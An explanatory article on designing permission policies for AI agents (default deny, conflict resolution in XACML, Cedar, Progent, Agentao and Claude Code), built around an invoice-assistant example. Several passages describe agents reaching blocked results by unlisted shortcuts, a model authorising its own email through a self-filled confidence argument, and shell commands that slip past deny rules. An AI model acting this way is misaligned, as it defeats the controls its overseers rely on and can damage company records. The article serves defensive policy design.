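The argument is about penalties inside a system's goal, but it also applies to a deny-list in a policy engine, because a refusal also blocks one option and leaves the goal in place. Suppose a later version of the assistant can edit records and prefers the quickest way to make supplier 4's records agree. Deleting the conflicting record takes one second, changing its amount takes two, marking it as a duplicate takes three, and getting a corrected invoice takes two days. If the company prohibits deletion, the assistant changes the amount. If the company prohibits that too, the assistant marks the record as a duplicate. The company needs three prohibitions before the assistant will get a corrected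 invoice, and unless whoever wrote the rules foresaw all three shortcuts, the company learns of the missed ones from damaged records. A single rule permitting only corrected invoices would have had the same effect from the start.

Arbital likewise concludes that AI systems should work within categories of strategies that people have actively approved. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he largely agreed, but he saw the argument as a reason to reject a whole type of design. He thought a system that maximises an explicit goal and needs a list of exceptions to behave well is hopeless for many reasons, and that reasonable people won't build one. The reply to him was that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers intended. A company that buys an agent can't inspect what the agent is pursuing,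 but it doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because both sides expect a list of exceptions to be a poor defence if the agent searches hard.

### Listing acceptable changes

The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, turned the idea of approved categories into an algorithm in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). The title refers to a standard example in AI safety, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way. Since nobody can list everything a robot might break, Turner proposed to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else".

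The method, called whitelisting, lists changes to objects, whereas an ordinary allow-list lists actions. It works as follows:

1. The agent divides what it perceives into objects and gives each one a probability of belonging to each class, such as "vase" or "shards".
2. A whitelist, learned from examples of acceptable behaviour, records which changes of class are acceptable. It has a direction, so permission to turn shards into a vase doesn't permit the reverse.
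3. After each action, the agent compares its new probabilities with the old ones.
4. If probability has moved between classes in a way that isn't on the whitelist, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount that moved.

For example, if the probability that an object is a vase falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the probability of shards rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the penalty is proportional to 0.7. The agent subtracts this penalty from its ordinary reward, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. In this respect, whitelisting is weaker than a policy engine that refuses the request.

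Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where the agent's reward depended only on reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The agent with the whitelist completed every level without breaking anything, at reasonable levels of noise in its perception. The worlds were tiny and the simulation supplied the object classes, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

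TurnTrout openly assumes that the world divides into distinct objects, that the agent's classes capture most of the harm it could do, and that the classes stay the same. An agent that isn't allowed to break a tiled floor might come to see the floor as separate tiles, and no longer count removing one as a change. The agent can also mistake side effects for noise if they happen slowly enough. It may also be "clingy", trying to prevent other people from making unlisted changes as well as avoiding them itself. One commenter thought this was the most damning fault, because a safeguard shouldn't make a well-behaved system worse.

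Whitelisting also misses harm involving information. Passing a strong magnet over a hard disk destroys the data, but the object is still a hard disk, so the action carries no penalty. This gap matters more for an office agent than broken vases do. A company's database divides neatly into objects, and a whitelist for it would be easy to write and check. It could allow an invoice to change from "unpaid" to "paid" but not a record to change from "present" to "absent". It would not catch the agent emailing one supplier's bank details to another, because that changes no record.

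Turner expected that an incomplete whitelist would make an agent miss opportunities but would not make it unsafe, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument applied to effects. He also suggested that an agent could ask people to add a change to the whitelist if its absence was blocking many otherwise good plans.

### How an allow-list can leave the same gaps

Default deny limits an agent to permitted requests, but the agent still searches among them for whichever serves its goal best. The agent can therefore still do as much harm as the worst use of any permitted request allows.

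The invoice assistant may pay supplier 3 in band 2 but not in band 5. The list doesn't limit the number of payments, so the assistant can make enough band 2 payments to reach a band 5 total. It may also email supplier 9, and the email may contain anything. The list already permits these requests, so changing the default for unmentioned requests wouldn't prevent them.

Coarse permissions cause a similar problem. Suppose the author saves time by permitting whole tools and writes "Allow: read, email, pay. Refuse everything else." This is an allow-list with default deny, and it permits 20 + 20 + 50 = 90 requests. A deny-list whose only line prohibits the 10 deletions permits the same 90. Default deny adds protection only when the company installs a new tool, which the allow-list would refuse and the deny-list would permit.

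### The case for permitting by default

A reasonably short allow-list is easy to write for a program with a fixed job. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, whose developers know what the app is for and can choose its permissions in advance. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, often with details missing, and people value it partly because it can work them out. In one of their examples, an agent summarising a GitLab issue finds that it depends on another issue and decides to summarise both. A policy that permitted only the first issue would have blocked this better answer.

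Refusals of this kind cost something every time, whereas the harm they prevent may be rare. A rough calculation shows when default permit is worth the risk. Let *V* be the value of an unmentioned request that turns out to be useful, *H* the cost of one that turns out to be harmful, and *q* the proportion that are harmful. Allowing them all is better than refusing them all if

(1 − *q*)*V* > *qH*, which is the same as *q* < *V* / (*V* + *H*).

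If a useful request saves 5 euros of staff time and a harmful one costs 495 euros, default permit saves money on average only if fewer than 1% of unmentioned requests are harmful. If a harmful request wastes at most a minute of staff time, worth 5 euros, the threshold rises to half. The formula assumes that the harmful share, *q*, is fixed. But an attacker who can influence the agent will deliberately choose harmful requests, as will an agent whose goal rewards them, and this can raise *q* far above what the company measured in an uneventful month.

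Default permit is therefore most reasonable when the harm is small or reversible, or when the possible actions are few enough to check them all. It also suits tasks whose harms are easier to list than their useful actions. Nobody could list in advance every public web page a research assistant might need to read, but "do not log in, buy anything or post anything" covers much of what could go wrong. For requests in between, the company can have the engine ask a person.

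Companies may neglect permissions they claim to believe in because of the problems refusals cause. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they were asked for their two main controls, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which put it last. Guardrails built into the AI ranked near the top, along with human oversight and containment from outside.

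The survey comes from Illumio (TechRadar, *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*), which sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies worry about missing limits. The ranking also doesn't show that three quarters of the companies have no list of permissions, since a company could have one and still name two other controls. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice-president, told Help Net Security that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. Companies plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent, he said, "but that day rarely comes". He advises writing down the three or four things the agent needs to do and restricting it to those.

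The list also needs upkeep. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports a survey by Cequence, another security vendor, in which only 49% of the organisations that limit agents' outside connections to an approved list had a dedicated team to maintain it.

### Open inside, closed at the edge

A company can use both defaults for the same agent if it separates the place where the agent works from the things it could damage. Suppose the invoice assistant has a sealed workspace with copies of the 20 invoices and 10 records. Inside the workspace, the assistant may do anything, including rewriting or deleting the copies and running any program. The originals are elsewhere, so after even the worst deletion the company would only have to make a fresh copy. Any request that would have an effect outside the workspace goes to the policy engine, which uses default deny and permits only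 the 10 emails and 16 payments. The author now has 26 requests to permit instead of 46, and the assistant has more freedom than under either of the original lists.

Web browsers work on a similar principle. A browser runs untrusted code, but, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, it restricts which outside scripts a page can load and which data those scripts can reach. They also describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that operate a browser. ceLLMate applies its policy to the messages that the browser exchanges with websites, where posting a comment looks different from reading one. Rules about individual clicks and keystrokes would make little sense, because the same click can have almost any effect.

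A sealed workspace also has to deny by default. If engineers build it by blocking every exit they can think of, they have written a deny-list, and the agent may find an exit they missed. It is safer to start with no exits and open only the ones the task requires.

Even a perfect seal doesn't control what passes through a permitted exit. The assistant could email any confidential file in the workspace to supplier 9, so the company should copy into the workspace only what the task needs. The assistant's corrected records must also eventually replace the originals for the work to be useful. That replacement is a request at the edge like any other, and if the engine approves it without checking what changed, any record the assistant deleted from the copy will disappear from the company's books.

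## Settling clashes between permissions and prohibitions

A default doesn't help when one rule permits a request and another prohibits it, so a policy with both kinds of rule also needs a way to settle clashes. Early access-control systems avoided the problem by having only permissions.

### How access control came to include prohibitions

The classic model is the *access matrix*, a table with a row for each user and a column for each file or other resource. Each cell lists what that user may do with that resource, and the system refuses everything else. Bruns and Huth point out in *Access Control via Belnap Logic* that a policy author who can list only permitted requests cannot state an explicit prohibition or a general rule with exceptions.

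Role-based access control gives permissions to roles, such as accounts clerk, and people get those permissions by holding the role. Attribute-based rules compare properties of the user, the resource and the circumstances. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with TinyTodo, an imaginary to-do list application. A role-based rule lets members of the admin team do anything, and an attribute-based rule lets users do anything to a list they own, including lists created later.

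A *negative authorisation* is a rule that denies access. It lets an administrator open a file to a whole department but withhold it from one member. *Supporting Multiple Access Control Policies in Database Systems* (Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati, 1996) proposed a model with both positive and negative authorisations. The model also separates authorisations that the system must always obey from those that allow exceptions.

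When Jajodia, Samarati and Subrahmanian wrote *A Logical Language for Expressing Authorizations*, most systems had one built-in policy for deciding requests. They called this a major drawback because administrators had to express every requirement through that policy. It was usually the "closed" policy, or default deny, according to *Flexible support for multiple access control policies* (2001) by Jajodia, Samarati and colleagues. Their flexible authorisation framework replaces the built-in policy with logical rules that administrators can add or delete, including both permissions and prohibitions.

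*A unified framework for enforcing multiple access control policies* describes these rules as "locally stratified". Roughly, the rules form layers, and a rule may rely on the absence of a conclusion only if a lower layer has already settled whether that conclusion holds. An administrator can therefore write "permit the request if no prohibition follows" and get a definite answer. Another administrator can settle clashes differently on the same system. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati describe this flexibility as a particularly important benefit of separating a policy from the mechanism that enforces it.

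### Five answers to the same clash

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant takes on two new suppliers, numbered 11 and 12. For simplicity, suppose also that its whole policy on payments now consists of three rules:

- **Company rule**, from the purchasing office: the assistant must not pay new suppliers.
- **Project rule**, from a project manager: the assistant may pay supplier 11.
- **Finance rule**, from the finance head: the assistant may make payments in bands 1 and 2.

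All three rules apply to a band 1 payment to supplier 11. The company and project rules clash over a band 4 payment to the same supplier, and the company and finance rules clash over a band 1 payment to supplier 12. Five common ways of settling these clashes give quite different answers:

| Method | Supplier 11, band 1 | Supplier 11, band 4 | Supplier 12, band 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition wins | refuse | refuse | refuse |
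| Permission wins | allow | allow | allow |
| First match wins (company, project, finance) | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| First match wins (project, company, finance) | allow | allow | refuse |
| More specific rule wins | allow | allow | no answer |
| Higher authority wins | allow | refuse | allow |

If prohibitions take precedence, the project rule has no effect, and the project manager may not realise this until a payment fails. If permissions take precedence, one carelessly written permission anywhere in the policy is enough to override the ban.

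Under "first match wins", the engine reads the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. The three rules can be ordered in six ways, which produce four different sets of answers to these requests. Sorting the list alphabetically may therefore change what the assistant can do.

One rule is more specific than another if it covers only some of the requests that the other covers. With 12 suppliers and 5 bands, there are 60 possible payments. The company rule covers 10 of them, and the project rule covers only 5 of those 10, so the project rule is more specific. The finance rule covers 24 payments, but only 4 of them are to new suppliers. Neither the finance rule nor the company rule is more specific than the other, so the method gives no answer for supplier 12.

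Counting requests would break the tie in favour of the company rule, since it covers 10 payments and the finance rule covers 24. But the result would flip if the company took on five more suppliers, because the company rule would then cover 35 payments and the finance rule 34. The assistant could then pay supplier 12 in band 1, although nobody had changed a rule.

The last row of the table applies when the finance head ranks above the purchasing office, which ranks above the project manager. If the board had written the company rule, the engine would refuse all three payments. An author's rank also doesn't show what the author meant. The finance head may have wanted only to exempt small payments from needing a second signature, without thinking about new suppliers.

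### Combining algorithms in XACML

OASIS, an industry standards body, publishes XACML 3.0, a language for access-control policies. A policy author chooses a *combining algorithm*, which turns the results of several rules into one. A rule or policy can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" if it doesn't cover the request, or "indeterminate" if something went wrong during evaluation.

- **Deny-overrides** returns "deny" if any rule does.
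- **Permit-overrides** returns "permit" if any rule does.
- **First-applicable** returns the result of the first rule that applies.
- **Only-one-applicable** combines whole policies, and returns "indeterminate" if more than one of them applies, even if they agree.
- **Deny-unless-permit** returns "permit" if any rule does, and "deny" in every other case.
- **Permit-unless-deny** returns "deny" if any rule does, and "permit" in every other case.

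"Deny-unless-permit" denies by default, but it also lets every permission override every prohibition, so the assistant could make all three disputed payments. The name is easy to misread because it sounds more cautious than that. An author who wants both default deny and prohibitions that win should choose deny-overrides and have the system refuse any request whose final result isn't "permit".

None of these standard algorithms compares rules by specificity or authority. A policy writer can approximate ranking by authority by choosing first-applicable and listing the rules in order of their authors' rank. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that adapts XACML's model to other data formats, keeps similar combining algorithms and lets users define their own.

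The algorithms also differ when a rule fails. Suppose the company rule identifies new suppliers by the date they joined, and supplier 11's record has no date. Under deny-overrides, XACML records that the failed rule might have returned "deny", so the combined result is "indeterminate" even though the project rule permits the payment. Permit-unless-deny ignores the failure and permits the payment.

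### Cedar's rule

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services with one fixed way of settling clashes. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. It denies every other request. If *P* is the set of requests that match some permit and *F* is the set that match some forbid, then Cedar allows exactly

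*P* \ *F*

which means the requests in *P* that are not in *F*. The order of the rules makes no difference, because it doesn't affect which requests belong to either set.

For the company's three rules, *P* contains 27 payments, because the finance rule permits 24 and the project rule permits 5, with 2 permitted by both. *F* contains the 10 payments to new suppliers, 7 of which are also in *P*. Cedar therefore allows 20 payments, all to established suppliers in bands 1 and 2.

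In TinyTodo, one rule permits every user to create a list and another forbids interns to create one, so interns can't create lists. Cutler and colleagues describe such prohibitions as guardrails. A new permit can enlarge *P* but can't remove anything from *F*, so a security team that forbids an action knows that no other team's permission will undo the ban. This is an advantage if many people can add permissions and few of them read the whole policy.

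Cedar weakens this guarantee by ignoring any rule that causes an error. If supplier 11's missing date caused an error in the company rule, only the project rule would apply, and the assistant could make the payment. Cedar's validator catches most such mistakes in advance by checking the rules against a description of the application's data. If the date is optional, the rule's author has to specify what happens without it, and the safe choice is to treat a supplier with no date as new.

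### Why an engine needs four outcomes

An engine eventually has to allow or refuse each request. Before it does so, there are two separate facts to establish: whether any rule permits the request, and whether any rule prohibits it. Bruns and Huth therefore use four outcomes, taken from a logic by Nuel Belnap. Here is how the company's 60 possible payments divide among them:

| Some rule permits it | Some rule prohibits it | Outcome | Example | Payments |
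|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | grant | supplier 4, band 1 | 20 |
| no | yes | deny | supplier 12, band 4 | 3 |
| yes | yes | conflict | supplier 11, band 1 | 7 |
| no | no | gap | supplier 4, band 4 | 30 |

Cedar refuses 40 of these payments, for three different reasons. The 3 denied payments need no fix if the company really wants to ban them. The people who wrote the conflicting rules need to discuss the 7 conflicts, and somebody may need to write a rule for the 30 gaps. A log that records only "refused" doesn't distinguish these cases.

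Bruns and Huth order the four outcomes by information and by permissiveness. A gap carries the least information and a conflict the most, with grant and deny in between. Deny is the least permissive outcome and grant the most, with gap and conflict in between. Merging two policies pools their information, so a grant and a gap make a grant, while a grant and a deny make a conflict. Deciding what to do about a conflict is a separate step. Bruns, Dantas and Huth also present this separation as a benefit of four-valued policies.

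Bruns and Huth show that settling each policy's gaps before a merger can create a conflict where there was none. In their example, a city wants to combine the policies of its two libraries. One lets the public use its coatroom, and the other has no coatroom and therefore no rule about one. Combining a grant with a gap sensibly gives a grant. But if the second library first turns its gap into a denial, the merged policy contains a conflict, which a cautious city will settle by denying access. The public then can't use the coatroom, even though nobody wanted to close it.

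Default permit causes the opposite mistake. Suppose one library bans dogs and the other has no rule about them. If the second library treats the missing rule as permission before the policies are merged, the merged policy again contains a conflict. A city that allows requests when rules conflict will then let dogs into both libraries, including the one that bans them.

The company could make the coatroom mistake with its own permissions if the project manager and the finance head kept separate policies. Without the company rule, pooling the two policies before applying default deny would permit 27 payments. If each policy applied default deny first and prohibitions won in the merger, a payment would need permission from both, and only 2 would be permitted. OASIS recommends deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny particularly for the top level of a policy, where the engine needs a definite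 answer and has nothing left to merge. When no rule applies to a request, XACML can pass "not applicable" up to that level, but it has no outcome for a conflict. Once deny-overrides has returned "deny", the result doesn't show that another rule permitted the request.

With four possible outcomes (grant, denial, conflict, and gap, meaning no answer), a policy author can build most ways of settling clashes from a few parts. Merging the policies and turning every conflict into a denial makes prohibitions win, while turning every conflict into a grant makes permissions win. For first-match or authority rules, Bruns and Huth provide a priority operator that uses the next policy's answer only where the first leaves a gap. They prove that their language can express any way of combining the four-valued answers of a fixed number of policies, including a majority vote among three.

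### Permission as an exception

The methods so far apply one principle to every clash. Defeasible logic lets a policy's author settle each clash separately. In this logic, a rule's conclusion normally follows, but another rule can defeat it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* uses it to treat an explicit permission as an exception to a prohibition. A policy consists of known facts, a set of rules and a *superiority relation*, which is a list of which rules are stronger than which others.

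The paper's example is a ban on using private cars at weekends when air pollution is high, with an exception for emergencies:

*r*₁: weekend, pollution ⇒ₒ ¬drive

*r*₂: emergency ⇒ₚ drive

The first arrow introduces an obligation, here the obligation not to drive, and the second introduces a permission. On a polluted weekend with an emergency, both rules apply. To derive the ban, the logic requires *r*₁ to be stronger than *r*₂. To derive an explicit permission to drive, it requires *r*₂ to be stronger than *r*₁. The outcome therefore depends on the priority:

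| Stronger rule | Is driving prohibited? | Is driving explicitly permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ (the ban) | yes | no |
| *r*₂ (the exception) | no | yes |
| neither | no | no |

In the last row the two rules block each other, and driving is only weakly permitted. A policy engine would treat a request to drive as one that no rule mentions and apply the default.

An exception doesn't work properly when written as an obligation. The paper's example is a rule against U-turns at traffic lights and a sign that allows them. If the sign created an obligation to make a U-turn, and that obligation were stronger than the ban, every driver who saw the sign would have to turn round. The exception needs to remove the ban without requiring a U-turn.

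A *defeater* is a rule that can prevent a conclusion but, in ordinary defeasible logic, can't establish one. If the emergency rule were written as a defeater, it would block the driving ban in much the same way as *r*₂ does. The paper finds little difference between the two forms, except that only a permissive rule can grant permissions in order of preference. For example, "the assistant may pay by transfer or, failing that, by card" would permit card payment only if the permission to pay by transfer didn't hold, perhaps because another rule prohibited transfers.

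An algorithm can work out everything that such a policy requires and explicitly permits in time proportional to the policy's size, which the paper measures as the number of rules plus the number of conditions and conclusions in them. The algorithm settles one statement at a time and then deletes it from the rules, so it can't make more deletions than there are occurrences of statements. This speed depends on each condition and conclusion being a single statement or its negation, rather than an arbitrary formula.

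The company could use the same method by ranking the project rule above the company rule. The assistant could then pay supplier 11 in any band without anyone editing the ban. The finance rule and the company rule would still block each other over supplier 12, so the default would decide those small payments until somebody ranked the two rules. The company must also avoid circular rankings, in which one rule beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. AgenticRei, a policy system for agents, also gives rules priorities.

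### Permission as derogation

*Norm-system revision* (Stolpe, 2010) reaches a similar result by changing the set of rules instead of ranking them. In law, *derogation* is the partial repeal of a law by a later one. Stolpe uses the word more broadly for any limit on a rule's scope through exceptions. One of his examples is a rule that organisations may process personal information *only* with the person's consent, under a statute or to honour an agreement with that person. The word "only" implies a general ban, and each listed case is an exception to it.

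Stolpe models this with *contraction*, an operation from the theory of how people revise their beliefs. Contracting a set of beliefs by one belief means removing that belief and enough of the others that it no longer follows from the rest. Stolpe applies the same operation to norms in input/output logic. Norway, for instance, requires shops to close on Sundays, except for those that sell mainly groceries and have less than 100 square metres of sales area. The general rule alone would require these small grocers to close too. Contraction removes that requirement and can keep the one for every other shop.

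*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* restates the resulting kind of permission, which Stolpe calls an *exemption*. An act is exempt in a given situation if the code prohibits it there, but contracting the code to make room for some stated permission removes the prohibition. For example, a small grocer's opening on a Sunday is exempt. Exemption is narrower than explicit permission, because an explicitly permitted act, such as voting at 18, isn't exempt if nothing in the code prohibited it in the first place.

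The original form of input/output logic treats a whole code as inconsistent if it permits adults to vote and prohibits prisoners from voting. Stolpe avoids this in *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) by giving explicit permissions priority over obligations. This works for a statute in which every permission is a deliberate exception, but it is risky for a policy with many authors. A project manager who wrote "the assistant may pay anyone on the project" would remove part of the company's ban without knowing the ban existed.

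### Making an exception when prohibitions always win

Under Cedar's rule, a permission can't be an exception to a prohibition. Suppose *r* is a payment to supplier 11. It belongs to *F*, because the company forbids payments to new suppliers. Cedar allows only *P* \ *F*, so however many permits an author adds to *P*, *r* stays outside the allowed set. The only remedy is to take *r* out of *F* by rewriting the prohibition:

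> The assistant must not pay new suppliers other than supplier 11.

This rule no longer forbids payments to supplier 11, but it doesn't permit them either, so the company still needs the project rule. If another prohibition covers supplier 11, such as a ban on paying foreign suppliers, somebody has to add the same exception to it. A project manager who needs an exception must either get the right to edit a company-wide ban or wait for someone with that right to add it.

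Rewriting a prohibition as an exception to a permission can also change more than the author intends. In TinyTodo, one rule permits users to create lists and to see which lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Cutler and colleagues consider a version that drops the second rule and adds an exception for interns to the first. Interns then can't see which lists they own either, because the exception applies to both actions.

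A company that expects many exceptions can rewrite the prohibition once, so that it refers to a list:

> The assistant must not pay new suppliers unless they are on the cleared list.

A project manager can then request an exception by asking the purchasing office to add a supplier to the list, and nobody has to change the rule again. But anyone who can edit the list can exempt a supplier from the ban, so the company should protect the list as carefully as the policy. In particular, the assistant must not be able to add suppliers to it.

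The company probably wants some prohibitions to have no exceptions. It may be willing to relax the ban on paying new suppliers but never the ban on deleting records. Bertino and colleagues drew this distinction between authorisations, and Bruns and Huth express it by putting a policy of absolute rules ahead of the ordinary one. The engine applies the ordinary rules, with their priorities and exceptions, only if no absolute rule covers the request. If the absolute rules include permissions as well as prohibitions, they can clash with each other, and no ordinary rule can settle the clash. The policy's writer can avoid this by making only prohibitions absolute.

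## Writing the rules for an agent's tool calls

A person can understand a line such as "Allow: pay suppliers 1–8 in bands 1–2", but a policy engine needs it in a form that it can compare with the tool name and arguments in a call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules.

### What a rule contains

A Progent rule has four parts:

- an effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid"
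- the name of one tool
- conditions on the tool's arguments, which must all be true for the rule to apply
- a fallback, which happens in place of a blocked call

The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, check a list's length or match text against a pattern. Rule writers can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the model. By default it returns a message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

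The engine decides a call in four steps:

1. Select the rules that name the call's tool.
2. Put the forbid rules before the allow rules.
3. Go through the rules in that order and apply the first one whose conditions are true of the call's arguments. A forbid rule blocks the call and triggers its fallback, and an allow rule lets the call through.
4. If no rule applies, block the call and use the default fallback.

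The engine therefore allows a call exactly when at least one allow rule matches it and no forbid rule does, as Cedar does.

### The invoice policy as rules

In slightly simplified notation, the company's policy for its invoice assistant looks like this:

```
allow  read_invoice   when { 1 ≤ invoice,  invoice ≤ 20 }
allow  send_email     when { 1 ≤ address,  address ≤ 10 }
allow  pay_supplier   when { 1 ≤ supplier, supplier ≤ 8,
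                             1 ≤ band,     band ≤ 2 }
forbid delete_record  when { true }, fallback: stop the agent
```

The three allow rules cover 20 + 10 + 16 = 46 requests. They have no fallbacks here because a call that matches an allow rule goes through, and a call that matches no rule gets the default fallback.

Here is how the engine decides three calls:

- **Pay supplier 4 in band 2.** Only the third rule names the payment tool. Its conditions are true, since 4 is between 1 and 8 and the band is no higher than 2, so the call goes through.
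- **Delete record 4.** Only the fourth rule names the deletion tool. Its condition is always true, so the engine blocks the call and stops the agent.
- **Pay supplier 9 in band 1.** The third rule is the only candidate again, but 9 is greater than 8, so it doesn't apply. With no other rule to try, the engine blocks the call by default and returns a message to the model.

The engine would block deletions even without the fourth rule, but the rule gives them a harsher fallback and stops anyone from permitting them later just by adding an allow rule.

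An organisation can also put a fixed "generic" policy above the policy for each task. The engine checks the task's policy only if no generic rule applies to the call. Shi and colleagues claim that the combination can never allow more than the generic policy does, but it can, because a task's policy can allow a call that the generic policy doesn't mention. If the company made its four rules generic, a task's policy could still permit an email to address 15. To rule that out for every task, the company would have to add a generic rule that explicitly forbids emails to addresses above 10, because default deny in the generic policy doesn't block a call that the task's policy allows.

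### Referring a call to a person

Nobody at the company has considered a payment to supplier 9, so the company may prefer to ask someone about it. In Progent, asking the user is one possible fallback for a blocked call. *Agentao* makes it a decision in its own right:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) ∈ {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Because the function depends on the state of the run as well as the call, the same call can get different answers at different times. *Agentao* works through the following checks and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

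1. If a fixed safety check marks the call as unsafe, the answer is DENY.
2. If the run is in read-only mode and the tool can change something, the answer is DENY.
3. If the call matches a denial set for this run, the answer is DENY.
4. If the call matches a rule written by the user or the host program, that rule gives the answer.
5. If the call matches a rule belonging to the current permission mode, that rule gives the answer.
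6. Otherwise the answer is PROMPT if the tool's description requires confirmation, and ALLOW if it doesn't.

Suppose the company uses the assistant for a month-end report and denies all payments for that run. The engine checks the run's denials first, so the assistant can't pay supplier 4 even though a host rule allows it. This lets someone restrict a single task without editing the permanent rules.

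The last step is a form of default permit. If the company installs a tool for changing bank details and the tool's description doesn't require confirmation, the engine will allow every change that no earlier check catches. The company can prevent this by adding a final host rule that returns PROMPT for everything else.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent drafts replies to customers' support tickets. The host lets it email a reply only if the call's "confidence" argument is at least 0.9. But the model fills in that argument, so it can authorise its own email by entering a high enough number. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* warned against this mistake. A safer condition would use a fact from the company's records, such as whether the customer has an open complaint.

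A referral also needs someone to answer it. In another of the paper's examples, a scheduler starts an agent to write a daily digest while nobody is watching. The host must decide in advance what such an agent may do, and a call that needs approval has to fail. The paper reports no measurements, so how well these checks work in practice is unknown.

A refusal should also tell the model what to do next. Progent's default message encourages it to try other tools or arguments, whereas Agentao's tells it not to attempt the same action by other means. Progent's wording suits an agent diverted by an attacker's text, which should return to the user's task. But an agent looking for a shortcut may read the same message as encouragement to find another that isn't blocked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, a second AI model, reviews calls in place of the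 user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a refusal in this mode tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program hands over to a person.

### Allow, ask and deny in coding agents

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, offer the same three answers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls them allow, ask and deny rules. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if one rule denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, a narrower rule can't allow the command that lists stored files. Denying a whole tool hides it from the model, while a narrower denial leaves the tool visible and blocks only the matching calls.

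A deny rule applies even in the mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The exception is that an add-on called a mod, if the user has installed it, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks when the session has neither centrally managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login.

OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes a similar order. When several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest decision, with "forbidden" first, then "prompt", then "allow". Google's *Policy engine*, a page about its Gemini CLI agent, describes the same three outcomes, and its example rule also has a numerical priority.

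Because of these differences, a policy can change meaning when an author moves it to another agent. The rule "PROMPT for everything else" works in Agentao if it comes last. In Claude Code, an ask rule that covers everything would override every allow rule, and somebody would have to approve all 46 permitted requests by hand. The author should leave that rule out, since Claude Code's manual mode already asks about most unlisted calls that could change something.

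### How often people approve

Anthropic's engineers first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

An experiment gives stronger evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same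 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Anthropic used this result to justify making auto mode the default on several plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that each additional prompt makes people less likely to notice the one that matters. A company whose staff approve the same harmless request every day should write an allow rule for it and keep prompts for unusual requests.

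### Tool, argument or effect

A rule can apply to a whole tool, to a call's arguments or to the call's effect. Rules about whole tools are the easiest to write but often permit too much. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence called tool\_filter, which selects the tools for each task and ignores their arguments. tool\_filter completed fewer tasks than Progent and let more attacks through. Removing a tool can make the task impossible, but an attacker can choose the arguments of any tool that remains.

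Rules about arguments are more precise, but permissions need more care than prohibitions. One bad argument is enough to justify refusing a call, whereas approving the call depends on all of them. In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule can test a single parameter of a built-in tool, but an allow rule can't use this form. Anthropic explains that one acceptable value doesn't establish that the whole call is safe. Progent lets an allow rule test any argument, but the rule permits every value of the arguments it doesn't test. If the payment tool also took an account number, the company's third rule would permit any account.

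Argument rules work well when the arguments describe what the call will do, but badly for a shell, a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. Suppose the company gives the assistant a shell on the computer that stores its records. The assistant could delete record 4 with the command "rm", with the delete option of "find", by overwriting the file, or with a short Python script. A rule that forbids commands beginning with "rm" stops only the first of these methods.

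Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a rule against "git push" doesn't match "git -C . push". Claude Code does catch some variations, because it checks each part of a joined command and ignores certain wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit. But Anthropic warns in the documentation that a deny rule covers the form that Claude usually writes and isn't a security boundary around the program.

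A permission that matches command text can also miss other ways of writing the same command. A rule that allows "curl", a download program, to fetch pages from "http://github.com/" doesn't match the same request with "https". This mistake usually does little harm, because the agent's software asks the user about the unmatched command. Permissions that are too broad are more dangerous. A rule that allows every "git" command also allows an option that makes git run another program. Even under default deny, permission to run any Python script allows a script that deletes record 4.

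As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent to allowing any command. Auto mode ignores these rules because the commands they cover would otherwise bypass the classifier.

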